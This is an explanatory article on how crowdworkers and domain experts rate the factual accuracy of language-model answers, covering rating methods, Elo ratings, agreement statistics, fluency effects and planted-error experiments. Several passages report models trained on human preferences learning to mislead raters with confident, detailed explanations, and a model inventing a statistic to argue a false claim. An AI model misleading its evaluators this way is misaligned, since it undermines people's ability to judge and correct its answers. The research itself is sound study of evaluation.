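# Expert and crowd raters for judging the factual accuracy of language-model answers

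## Who rates language-model answers, and how the scores are made

Language models are programs that generate text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use them to answer questions. Developers and researchers ask people to judge those answers. Many of these raters are crowdworkers, who find short paid tasks through an online platform and usually have no training in the subject. Others are domain experts, who are trained in the answer's field. Either group may have to judge factual accuracy, which is whether an answer's claims about the world are true, regardless of how well it reads.

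Developers use human ratings to compare models. A simple program can mark a multiple-choice test, but a request for advice or a page of explanation has many acceptable answers and no answer key. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) described a single overall score from human raters as the de facto standard for evaluating such open-ended text. Language models now do much of the judging, but researchers still check these automatic judges against people. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) found 17 benchmarks for systems that write research reports, and the developers of 12 had compared the automatic scores with human ones.

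Developers also use ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer collects people's preferences between answers, usually fits a second model to predict those preferences, and trains the chatbot to give answers with higher predicted ratings. If raters favour a false answer, the mistake can distort both the comparison between models and the training of the next one.

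This work takes thousands of ratings, which crowd platforms supply quickly and cheaply. Hosking and colleagues paid workers on Prolific £0.30 to score a pair of answers, or £0.60 to check a pair for errors. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical error check on two answers took under three minutes, although the instructions told workers to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) obtained 5,280 comparisons from 377 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Their experts cost more, so 20 of them judged a sample of 200. Hwang and colleagues paid specialists an average of $31 an hour, and one comparison of three research reports took 45 to 50 minutes, though the reports were far longer than a chatbot's usual reply.

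Researchers who hire crowdworkers screen them mostly for diligence. Wu and Aji admitted only workers in the United States with more than 5,000 completed assignments and a success rate of at least 99%. Hosking and colleagues included decoy answers that a model had written for a different prompt, and workers scored them below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the workers read the answers. But workers can recognize an off-topic answer without knowing the topic, so those who pass the check may still miss factual errors such as a wrong date.

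### What raters do

The simplest task is a choice between two answers. Wu and Aji showed workers a question with two answers side by side. Each worker had to wait 20 seconds before picking the better answer or declaring a tie. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a public website of the same name where scientists do something similar. A researcher types in a question about the scientific literature, reads two answers with citations from models that the site picks at random, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both bad". Without the last option, voters can only pick a winner or declare a tie, even when both answers are false. By January 2026 the site had 20,832 votes, of which only 587 were "both bad".

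A rater can also score one answer at a time. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of workers to rate each answer from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important, and told them to imagine how happy they would be with it as users. A choice between answers and a mark out of five both give an overall score, a single verdict on the whole answer rather than on each claim. A second group answered yes or no to a list of possible faults, including whether the answer was factually incorrect. These workers judged accuracy directly, but a "yes" doesn't show how many claims are false or which ones.

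Claim-level checking closes that gap by having raters judge each claim separately against evidence. A claim is one checkable assertion, often a sentence or part of one. In *VISTA* (2025), undergraduates with training in linguistics judged claims from model-written dialogue against reference documents and were paid a flat $200 for less than seven hours' work. The specialists Hwang and colleagues hired picked five to eight central claims in each report and checked whether the cited sources supported them. Both groups compared claims with documents. A claim can match its source and still be false if the source is wrong, so raters checking for support and raters checking for truth may judge the same sentence differently.

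The choice of rating task can change how models rank. Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, had people rate the same eight texts from four models in four ways: paired choices, five-point scores, yes-or-no criteria, and picking the best and worst of a set. GPT-4 came first every time, but the order of the other three changed, and the model rankings from paired choices and from best-and-worst picks showed no correlation. These results are tentative because each method had only five participants. *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026) reports the same problem in another small study, in which two raters judged four systems on 27 questions and two ways of asking them produced different rankings.

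Hwang and colleagues found a related problem with overall preferences. They had an automatic judge score how fully each report covered its topic. Across 60 pairs of reports, these scores matched specialists' overall preference in 25.0% of pairs and their ratings of coverage in 58.3%. For the share of citations that supported their claims, the two figures were closer, at 53.3% and 50.0%, so the specialists may have given some weight to citations without being asked about them. Still, to measure a particular quality, such as accuracy, it is better to ask raters about it directly.

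### Who counts as an expert

Researchers have called very different kinds of people "experts." Wu and Aji required their experts to have a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country, which had more to do with command of English than with knowledge of any subject. Their questions were general, such as how to deal with stress. Hosking and colleagues acted as the experts themselves, and put the word in quotation marks for that reason. They annotated 300 examples for each type of error and conceded that their judgments were not strictly unbiased, since they knew what the experiment was meant to test.

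Other teams chose raters for their knowledge of the field. Zhao and colleagues began with 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and gave them an hour's training. Hwang and colleagues hired five freelance professionals through the job site Upwork, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. In the "near-expert" condition, these specialists chose questions within or close to their own area. In the "deep-expert" condition, they wrote new questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* used two graduate students with legal training, neither of them a practising attorney.

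Self-description is the weakest criterion for choosing experts, at least on the evidence of *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026). Raters had to decide whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Prolific workers who declared expertise in the English language got 68.5% right, and those who declared none got 69.0%. Local students with a background in English got 80.8%. According to the paper, the self-declared experts probably did no better than other workers because Prolific's description of the category didn't make clear that it meant linguistics. Whether experts beat crowdworkers in a study therefore depends heavily on how the researchers chose the experts.

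### From votes to ratings

To turn thousands of separate votes into a league table, researchers often use Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each model has a rating R, and the probability that model A wins against model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a rating of 1,100 should thus beat one with 1,000 about 64% of the time, since 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) ≈ 0.64.

After each vote, both ratings change by K × (result − expected result), where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Wu and Aji set K, which controls the size of the change, to 32. With that value, the favourite in the example gains about 11.5 points if it wins and drops about 20.5 if it loses, because an upset moves the ratings more than an expected result does. The final ratings depend on the order of the votes, so Wu and Aji repeated the calculation 10,000 times in random orders. Zhao and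 colleagues avoided this problem with the Bradley–Terry model, a form of logistic regression that fits every language model's rating to all the votes at once.

Only the difference between two models' ratings matters. In the SciArena table of January 2026, OpenAI's o3 led with 1,151 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 followed with 1,126. Under the Elo formula, o3 has about a 54% chance of winning a vote against Opus 4.1 and about an 86% chance against the lowest-rated model, which had 830. These percentages are the chances that voters will prefer o3's answer. If voters prefer a well-written false answer, the model gains as many points as it would for a true one.

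### Agreement and correctness

Researchers usually report how often their raters gave the same verdict. The raw percentage can overstate the raters' reliability, because two people who mark nearly every answer as correct will agree most of the time by chance. Several statistics adjust for chance agreement, but they can give very different results on the same data.

Suppose two raters judge the same 200 claims, and each marks 190 of them (95%) as correct. Both accept 181 claims and both reject one. Of the other 18, each rater accepts nine that the other rejects. They therefore agree on 182 of the 200 claims, or 91%.

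Cohen's kappa is the most common correction. Honda and Ohyama (2020), in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, give it as

kappa = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_a is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. For kappa, "chance" means that each rater hands out labels at random but in their usual proportions. Two people who say "correct" 95% of the time would then agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 of the claims. Kappa is (0.91 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.05, barely better than luck.

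Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. The statistician Kilem Gwet reasoned that raters agree by luck only when at least one of them is guessing, and that a guess matches the other verdict half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet inferred it from the labels, assuming less guessing when the labels are more lopsided. Chance agreement becomes 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of "correct" verdicts. Here that is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and AC1 is (0.91 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095), or about 0.90.

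Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle any number of raters, missing ratings and ordered scales such as 1 to 5, so it suits crowd studies in which each worker sees only a few items. For the 200 claims, alpha is just above 0.05, close to kappa.

All of these figures are calculated correctly. The AC1 of 0.90 mostly reflects the 181 claims that both raters accepted. The kappa of 0.05 reflects how rarely they agreed on the other 19, which at least one of them rejected. They both rejected only one. Kappa is more informative here for someone looking for errors, though it can also be low for careful raters when false claims are rare. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) reports the same paradox among three evaluators who classified 57 clinical trials. All three agreed in 84.2%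 of cases on whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, yet kappa was 0.042 and AC1 was 0.881.

So agreement figures on different measures cannot be compared directly. Wu and Aji report a kappa of 0.08 between crowdworkers and experts, Hosking and colleagues an AC1 of 0.64 among crowdworkers who marked factual errors, and Zhao and colleagues a weighted kappa of 0.76 between researchers. These figures do not show that Hosking's crowdworkers agreed eight times as well as Wu and Aji's raters. Verbal labels do not make the measures comparable either. A popular scale quoted by Honda and Ohyama labels a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", but the scale is inappropriate for AC1, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. Even a raw percentage depends on the rules for counting agreement. Hwang and colleagues'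 specialists agreed on 55.0% of comparisons when a tie from one rater and a preference from the other counted as disagreement, and on 82.9% when such cases earned half credit.

These statistics also don't measure correctness. Two raters who accept every claim without reading it agree 100% of the time and get a perfect AC1 of 1. (Kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.) Or suppose that 30 of the 200 claims in the earlier example are false. The two raters rejected only 19 claims between them, so both accepted at least 11 of the false ones, and each of these missed errors counts as agreement.

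Two raters seldom make the same random mistake, so a few extra raters will outvote it. Mistakes are harder to remove when they share a cause, such as when both raters find the same falsehood plausible or neither looks it up. Zec and colleagues saw this in their own evaluators, who lacked the expertise to tell rarer trial designs from the standard one and leaned towards the standard label. The evaluators still agreed unanimously on 71.9% of trials. Hosking and colleagues described their crowdworkers' agreement as good, but in a follow-up experiment the crowdworkers marked 4.3% of ordinary outputs as factually wrong, while the researchers marked 20.3%.

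Agreement with a crowd is also a questionable target for an automatic judge. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 Prolific workers rated 900 chatbot responses on how well they supported the user's agency, not on factual accuracy. Scores from OpenAI's o3 agreed with the workers' average score better than individual workers' scores agreed with the average of their peers (0.583 against 0.320). The researchers inspected cases where o3's and the workers' scores differed, and tended to prefer o3's.

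To measure how often raters are correct, researchers need a gold label, the verdict they treat as correct, for at least some of the claims. They can hide these claims, called known-answer items, among the others and count how many each rater judges correctly. This measure is only as reliable as the gold labels, which usually come from other people.

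## Why style can stand in for accuracy in a rater's judgement

A rater can see an answer's style, including its length, layout, tone and fluency, just by reading it. To judge whether a claim is true, the rater must already know the subject or look the claim up. Most rating tasks leave time to look up only a few claims, so the rater has to judge the rest on something else, and style is the easiest thing to use.

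### How much a few checks can catch

Suppose an answer has 20 sentences and three of them are false. A rater who doesn't know the subject picks sentences at random, looks each one up and always reaches the right verdict. With one check, the chance of meeting a false sentence is 3/20, or 15%. With three, the chance that every checked sentence is true is

17/20 × 16/19 × 15/18 ≈ 0.60

so the rater meets a false one about 40% of the time. Five checks raise this to 60%, and it takes 11 to pass 90%.

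Checking is also slow. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers took an average of 2.53 minutes to judge each claim, using ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had already picked out. At that pace, five checks would take nearly 13 minutes and 11 would take nearly 28. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers typically spent three minutes or less on a pair of answers, which is enough time to check about one claim in one of the two answers.

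Raters can also misjudge the sentences they check. Even with the paragraphs in front of them, Si and colleagues' workers judged only 73% of claims correctly, where guessing would get 50%. These claims were harder than most because people had written them to fool readers. If a rater recognizes three-quarters of the false sentences they look up, five checks catch an error 48% of the time instead of 60%.

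Suppose a rater compares the first answer with a second that has no false sentences but clumsier prose. The rater picks the accurate answer if they find an error in the other one, and otherwise picks the better-written one. If the rater checks one sentence of the flawed answer, the flawed answer wins 85% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 300 Elo points. With five checks, it still wins 40% of the time. Real raters don't follow style this mechanically, but even a mild preference for good prose helps the flawed answer whenever the rater misses its errors.

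Subject knowledge makes each check cheaper. A specialist can judge many sentences from memory while reading. If that covers 12 of the 20, and the errors are no likelier to fall among the other eight, the chance of meeting at least one is

1 − (8 × 7 × 6)/(20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 0.95

before the specialist has searched for anything. Specialists also have a better idea of which sentences look suspicious and where to look them up, so they needn't choose at random. Outside their own field they lose most of these advantages, and each check costs them nearly as much time as it costs anyone else.

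### Fluency, halo and surface cues

Raters need a substitute for checking, and research on processing fluency, which is how easy something feels to take in, helps explain why they may treat good writing as evidence of truth. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some in colours that stood out and others in colours that were harder to read. The students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance and the hard-to-read ones true at chance level.

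The effect was small. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2015) puts it at 0.13 standard deviations and contrasts it with the effect of repetition, which also makes statements easier to process. A meta-analysis of 70 studies found that repeating a statement raised its perceived truth by 0.49 standard deviations.

In *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) compared how judgements of truth are affected by how easily people see the words and how easily they grasp the meaning. People read a set of trivia statements, then rated the truth of new statements and paraphrases of the ones they had read, shown in high or low contrast. On a six-point scale, high contrast raised the average rating from 4.26 to 4.36, while familiar content raised it from 4.09 to 4.52. A second experiment with 102 people gave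 the same pattern, with gains of 0.24 for contrast and 0.82 for familiar content. The researchers concluded that people rely more on ease of understanding than on ease of seeing when they judge truth. If this carries over to chatbots, a smooth explanation should sway raters more than a clean font.

Not every fluency finding has replicated. Hansen and Wänke reported in 2010 that people were more likely to believe trivia when it was worded concretely rather than abstractly. *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* (Henderson and colleagues, 2019) describes a preregistered replication whose results were inconsistent with the original. This matters here because two chatbot answers are more likely to differ in wording than in colour contrast. The fluency experiments provide a plausible mechanism, but they don't measure how much good writing adds to a rater's score.

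People can also learn to treat fluency as a sign that a statement is false. Silva and colleagues describe an experiment by Christian Unkelbach in which participants judged easy statements and learned after each one whether they were right. All the true statements were in faint, hard-to-read colours and all the false ones in strong colours. Afterwards, participants judged new statements in faint colours more likely to be true. But when Silva and colleagues trained people in this way and then varied both colour and repetition, participants applied the lesson only to colour and still judged repeated statements truer. Feedback on known-answer items might similarly teach raters to distrust one stylistic feature without making them warier of others.

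The halo effect, the tendency for an overall impression to spread to judgments of separate qualities, is a second way style can affect perceived accuracy. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after noticing that officers' ratings of their subordinates' intelligence, physique and leadership matched too closely to be independent. A rater who likes an answer may likewise rate it as more accurate. Asking about accuracy separately therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were asked separately about factual errors and still reported fewer when an answer sounded assertive.

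Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model describes when surface cues matter most in persuasion. People weigh the content of a message when they are both able and motivated to do so. Otherwise they rely on cues such as the number of arguments or the speaker's apparent expertise. In a 1984 paper, Petty and Cacioppo had students read either three or nine arguments for a new compulsory exam, some strong and some weak. Students who thought the exam would never affect them found nine arguments more convincing than three, even when the arguments were weak. Those who expected to sit the exam gave more weight to the quality of the arguments. A crowdworker who receives a flat fee to judge an unfamiliar topic is closer to the first group, because even a conscientious worker lacks the knowledge to weigh the content and earns no more for getting it right.

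The evidence on individual differences in motivation is more mixed. The model predicts that the strength of an argument will matter more to people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. A large replication project, Many Labs 3, failed to find this in 2016, but Luttrell, Petty and Xu found it the next year with revised materials. *Truthiness, the illusory truth effect, and the role of need for cognition* reports five experiments that found very little evidence that the trait changed "truthiness", in which a photograph that proves nothing makes a claim seem truer. People high in the trait may even have been more susceptible to the effect of repetition, which also makes claims seem truer. Hiring raters who enjoy effortful thinking is therefore probably no substitute for hiring raters who know the subject.

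### What lay readers believe

Several teams have tested readers on chatbot answers or on text made to look like them. Most participants were members of the public who judged how far to believe an answer, and the researchers often told them not to search. The results therefore best show what happens when a rater doesn't check.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They calculated the probability that a participant had more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which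 the participants couldn't see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in those probabilities about which answers were doubtful.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the explanations varied in length. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Some answers had no explanation, only an opening phrase such as "I am not sure". Participants had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, a preference also found in public votes on chatbots. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The opening phrase also had a strong effect on their confidence, which was highest for "I am sure", lower for "I am somewhat sure" and lowest for "I am not sure".

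These participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. On the multiple-choice questions, they accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, their own answers were right 33% of the time and the model's 39%. Feeling knowledgeable did not help much either. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, people who expected to get more than half the questions on a topic right scored 0.600 at telling good answers from bad, and the others scored 0.579. Steyvers and colleagues found no evidence that this difference was real.

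Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effects of explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but not search for themselves. The table shows how often their final answer matched Theta's.

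| What came with Theta's answer | Matched a correct answer | Matched a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without an explanation or sources, people accepted wrong ones more often than correct ones, probably because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly. The differences down each column are more informative. An explanation made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong, while sources on their own raised acceptance of correct answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well Theta had justified its answer. With an explanation but no sources, correct answers averaged 5.52 and wrong ones 5.51.

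Sources helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the answer they were shown was wrong, participants gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a link and 24.2% if they did not. Opening the links may not explain the whole difference, because participants chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. They also spent about twice as long on the question (2.11 minutes against 1.08). Some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, so citations are another feature of style for a rater who never opens them.

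### Checking a claim with a wrong answer in view

Si and colleagues gave participants a task closer to a fact-checker's. They divided 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16 and asked each person to judge 20 claims, half of them true. One group saw only the claims and got 59% right. A second group also read Wikipedia paragraphs and got 73%, while a third read GPT-3.5's verdict and explanation instead and got 74%. The third group took 1.01 minutes per claim, compared with 2.53 for the second.

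The averages are similar, but the accuracy of people who read the explanation depended heavily on whether GPT-3.5 was correct. Its verdict was correct for 78% of the claims in the test set, and on those claims these readers were right 87% of the time. When it was wrong, they were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who saw no evidence and 54% for people who read the paragraphs. Participants often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others said they trusted the model because they knew nothing about the topic.

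A fourth group saw both the explanation and the paragraphs. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read more than the explanation, and many said they relied mainly on the paragraphs. But when the explanation was wrong, they judged the claim correctly only 43% of the time, compared with 54% for the group that saw only the paragraphs. With 16 people in a group, that gap could be partly due to chance. It matters because raters of chatbot answers are always in the fourth group's position: they read a fluent case for the claim before they look at any evidence.

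The last group read two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% when the single explanation would have been wrong. It fell from 87% to 73% when the single explanation would have been right, because GPT-3.5 could also write a persuasive case for the wrong side. For one false claim, about a baseball manager's ranking, it made up a supporting statistic. About 42% of the reasons participants gave concerned which side argued better.

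### The same words in a chat window

The format of a text can affect whether people believe it, even when the words stay the same. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) ran two preregistered experiments with 1,222 people. Participants saw or heard the same short texts presented as a Wikipedia article, a recording of ChatGPT typing a reply, or speech from Amazon's Alexa assistant. Half the texts contained factual or logical errors, such as advice to make a loud noise near a wolf so that it wouldn't notice you.

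In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate texts from flawed ones when they heard them from the voice assistant than when they read them as an encyclopaedia entry. For the typed chatbot, which is closer to what raters see, the difference from the encyclopaedia was significant only in the second experiment. Removing the brand names in that experiment made no difference. Participants said they generally trusted online encyclopaedias more than chatbots or voice assistants, but they found the same text more credible when it seemed to come from a chatbot or voice assistant. A rater's stated scepticism about chatbots is therefore weak evidence that the rater will be sceptical of a particular answer.

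Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, found a clearer effect of the chat format. They showed 405 people in Poland two true and two false health texts as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. On a five-point scale, the false texts averaged 2.17 as an article, 2.56 as a chat and 2.83 as a forum post. The true texts averaged between 3.09 and 3.20 in all three formats. Frequent chatbot users believed the chat version at least as much as people who rarely used chatbots.

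Conversation alone may not explain this effect, because the article had a photograph and the forum post came from a username that suggested medical expertise. The study also used only two false texts, one of them promoting urine therapy, so the size of the effect could be quite different for other claims. Still, both studies suggest that format can make false material more believable without doing as much for true material. A rater who compares two answers in identical chat windows avoids part of this problem, since any boost from the window applies to both. The boost can still distort a rater's verdict on whether a single answer is true.

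### Contradictions give the reader something to check

Readers without subject knowledge can still notice when an answer contradicts itself. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered "yes" but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, putting Brazil's share at roughly half. People accepted a wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent. Contradictions were also the most common reason Si and colleagues' participants gave for rejecting a wrong explanation, at 40.7%.

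Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, asked 252 people to read one, two or three model-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. When the passages disagreed, readers thought less of the AI's abilities and did better on questions about what they had read. The effect was larger with two passages than with three.

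Side-by-side rating also helps raters choose which claims to check. If one answer names Germany and the other the United Kingdom, the rater can see that at least one is wrong and look up that claim. This is much more useful than checking a sentence picked at random. The comparison doesn't help with errors that both answers share or with claims that appear in only one of them, and a rater who doesn't look anything up may still decide which answer is right by its style.

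### When good writing is a fair cue

A defender of crowd ratings could argue that it is reasonable for raters to trust a well-written answer. If people who know a subject tend to write about it more clearly, good writing is evidence of knowledge. Silva and colleagues give similar reasons for trusting repeated statements. People mostly pass on what they believe to be true, and a fact has one true version but many false ones, so any particular false version should come up less often than the true one.

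How well style indicates accuracy depends on how often inaccurate answers are also well written. Suppose 60% of answers are accurate, and 90% of the accurate answers read well but only 45% of the inaccurate ones do. An answer that reads well then has a 75% chance of being accurate, so a rater with no time to check should take style into account. If 90% of the inaccurate answers read well too, the chance drops back to 60%, the same as for any answer, and good writing no longer helps the rater.

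It's hard for a person to write a detailed and orderly page about a subject they don't understand, so in human writing those qualities are often a sign of accuracy. A language model can write such a page whether or not its facts are right. When Kim and colleagues asked a model to justify each answer, correct and incorrect explanations got nearly identical ratings. This was a severe test, since models aren't usually told to defend a falsehood. Steyvers and colleagues had participants read explanations that models gave for answers they had chosen themselves. The participants did slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, which suggests that ordinary explanations help raters judge accuracy only a little.

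*Truth feels easy* reports five experiments with 712 people in which true statements seemed easier to read than false ones. The paper's explanation is that knowing a statement is true makes it easier to process. If so, the feeling of ease is least reliable as a guide to accuracy when raters don't already know the answer and so need one.

Style also becomes a less reliable cue to accuracy when developers train models on ratings that reward it. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that such training is one reason models write overconfident explanations. People prefer detailed answers, so models trained on their preferences write more detail, whether or not the answers are right. They also suggest that a model that has committed to an answer then writes whatever best supports it. Either process would make wrong answers read more like right ones. Style could still help a rater choose between a weak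 model that writes garbled prose and a much stronger one, but it would be a poor way to choose between two models that both write well.

Developers could also make style more informative. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses in which the explanation's wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared when that confidence was low. Participants were then better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because they still didn't know enough to correct the answers they could now see were doubtful.

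## Experiments that plant errors or change an answer's tone and length

The experiments on lay readers mostly measured what people believed. Raters, by contrast, are told what to judge and often compare two answers. To test whether style misleads them too, researchers need answers whose accuracy they know and whose style they can change. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write false statements into some answers and keep others short. Hosking and colleagues had models answer in a cautious or a confident tone. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human preferences. All three studies used models from around 2023, which were much weaker than current ones.

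### Long answers with errors against short correct ones

Wu and Aji began with a public set of 80 questions. They removed those on mathematics, coding and numerical estimation, which take extra skill to judge, and those that asked for creative writing or role-play. That left 40 questions that most people could answer. GPT-4 then wrote 12 answers to each. Six were about 100 words long: a correct one, one with a minor factual error, one with about three minor errors, one with about three major errors, and two that were accurate but had spelling or grammar mistakes. The other six followed the same pattern but were about 50 words long. The researchers read every answer and edited those in which GPT-4 had not followed its instructions.

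The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. The major ones were false facts and bad advice, some of it absurd. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

Crowdworkers compared every pair of answers to each question in both orders. The 20 experts, who qualified by having a master's degree, judged ten pairs each and took about two minutes per pair. The version of the paper published in January 2025 has the same ratings as the 2023 preprint, so it isn't a second test. It adds that the experts attended two tutorials on the rating criteria but mentions none for the crowdworkers, so the tutorials may explain some of the difference between the groups.

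The table gives the Elo ratings for the answers in good English, first when raters chose the better answer overall and then when they judged accuracy alone.

| Answer | Crowd, overall | Experts, overall | Crowd, accuracy | Experts, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1,091 | 1,162 | 1,056 | 1,180 |
| Long, one minor error | 1,074 | 1,137 | 1,026 | 1,090 |
| Long, several minor errors | 1,032 | 1,024 | 1,036 | 1,044 |
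| Long, several major errors | 1,025 | 892 | 1,030 | 963 |
| Short, correct | 970 | 1,029 | 963 | 1,040 |
| Short, one minor error | 1,002 | 964 | 978 | 898 |
| Short, several minor errors | 952 | 873 | 978 | 931 |
| Short, several major errors | 937 | 832 | 955 | 787 |

When both answers were long, crowdworkers slightly preferred the correct one to the one with major errors. The 66-point gap implies that the correct answer would win 59% of the time. Halving the correct answer's length reversed this preference. The crowd rated the long answer with major errors at 1,025 and the short correct one at 970, which gives the erroneous answer a 58% chance of winning. Experts rated the same two answers at 892 and 1,029, which gives the erroneous one a 31% chance.

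Careless clicking can't fully explain the crowd's ratings. Random choices would pull every rating towards the starting value of 1,000 and shrink all the gaps between ratings in roughly the same proportion. But crowdworkers rated the long correct answer 121 points above the short correct one, close to the experts' gap of 133, and only 66 points above the long answer with major errors, compared with 270 for the experts. The crowdworkers evidently noticed how much an answer contained but gave its errors about a quarter of the weight that the experts did.

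Experts also preferred longer answers. Wu and Aji report that the longer answer won 57.1% of the crowd's choices and 51.9% of the experts', and conclude that the experts had the weaker bias. But those percentages include pairs of almost equal length and pairs in which the longer answer had more errors. When long and short versions of the same kind of answer are compared, the experts appear to have the stronger bias. The long version was rated higher in all six cases, by an average of 154 points among experts and 93 among crowdworkers.

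Raters preferred longer answers in accuracy scores as well as overall scores. Experts rated the long correct answer 140 points higher for accuracy than the short one, and crowdworkers rated it 93 points higher, though neither answer had planted errors. This preference is harder to defend for accuracy than for an overall score, where 100 words of sound advice can be more useful than 50.

### Asking about accuracy separately

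Wu and Aji collected the accuracy ratings as part of a proposed fix. They wanted to replace the single overall score with separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language, so that credit for a long answer's detail would not hide its errors.

Judging accuracy alone did not help the crowdworkers. The long correct answer's lead over the long one with major errors fell from 66 points to 26, so the correct answer would win only 54% of the time. The long answer with major errors still beat the short correct one, with an implied win rate of 60%. Among the short answers, the crowd rated the correct one and the one with major errors almost equally for accuracy, at 963 and 955. The researchers titled this section of the published paper "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!"

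On accuracy, experts again favored the short correct answer over the long one with major errors, which had a 39% chance of winning. That is slightly worse than the 31% from their overall choices, though the sample is too small for this difference to mean much. Only GPT-4 clearly improved. The long answer's chance of beating the short one fell from 21% in GPT-4's overall ratings to 11% in its accuracy ratings. Asking about accuracy separately can direct a judge's attention to it, but the judge must still be able to recognize the errors.

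### How far to trust the expert ratings

The expert ratings rest on only 200 comparisons among 12 kinds of answer. Each kind appeared about 33 times, but experts compared any particular pair only about three times, so the 31% figure comes mostly from how the two kinds of answer did against the other ten. Wu and Aji defend the sample size by noting that the US Chess Federation considers 25 games enough to assess a player.

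A rough calculation that treats the comparisons as independent gives a standard error of about 80 points for the difference between two expert ratings. The short correct answer's 137-point lead over the long answer with major errors is less than twice that, so it could be partly luck. The 270-point penalty for major errors in long answers is more than three times the standard error, so it is much less likely to be luck. Each kind of answer appeared 880 times in the crowd's comparisons, which gives a standard error of about 16 points, so the false answer's 55-point lead is also unlikely to be luck.

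The kappa of 0.08 between crowdworkers and experts is harder to interpret. It compares single verdicts on the 200 shared pairs, and experts declared a tie in 20% of their comparisons while crowdworkers did so in 9.3%. Many pairs were also close, such as two long answers that differed by one invented name. The paper doesn't report how well experts agreed with each other, so readers can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the crowdworkers and how much from the difficulty of the choices.

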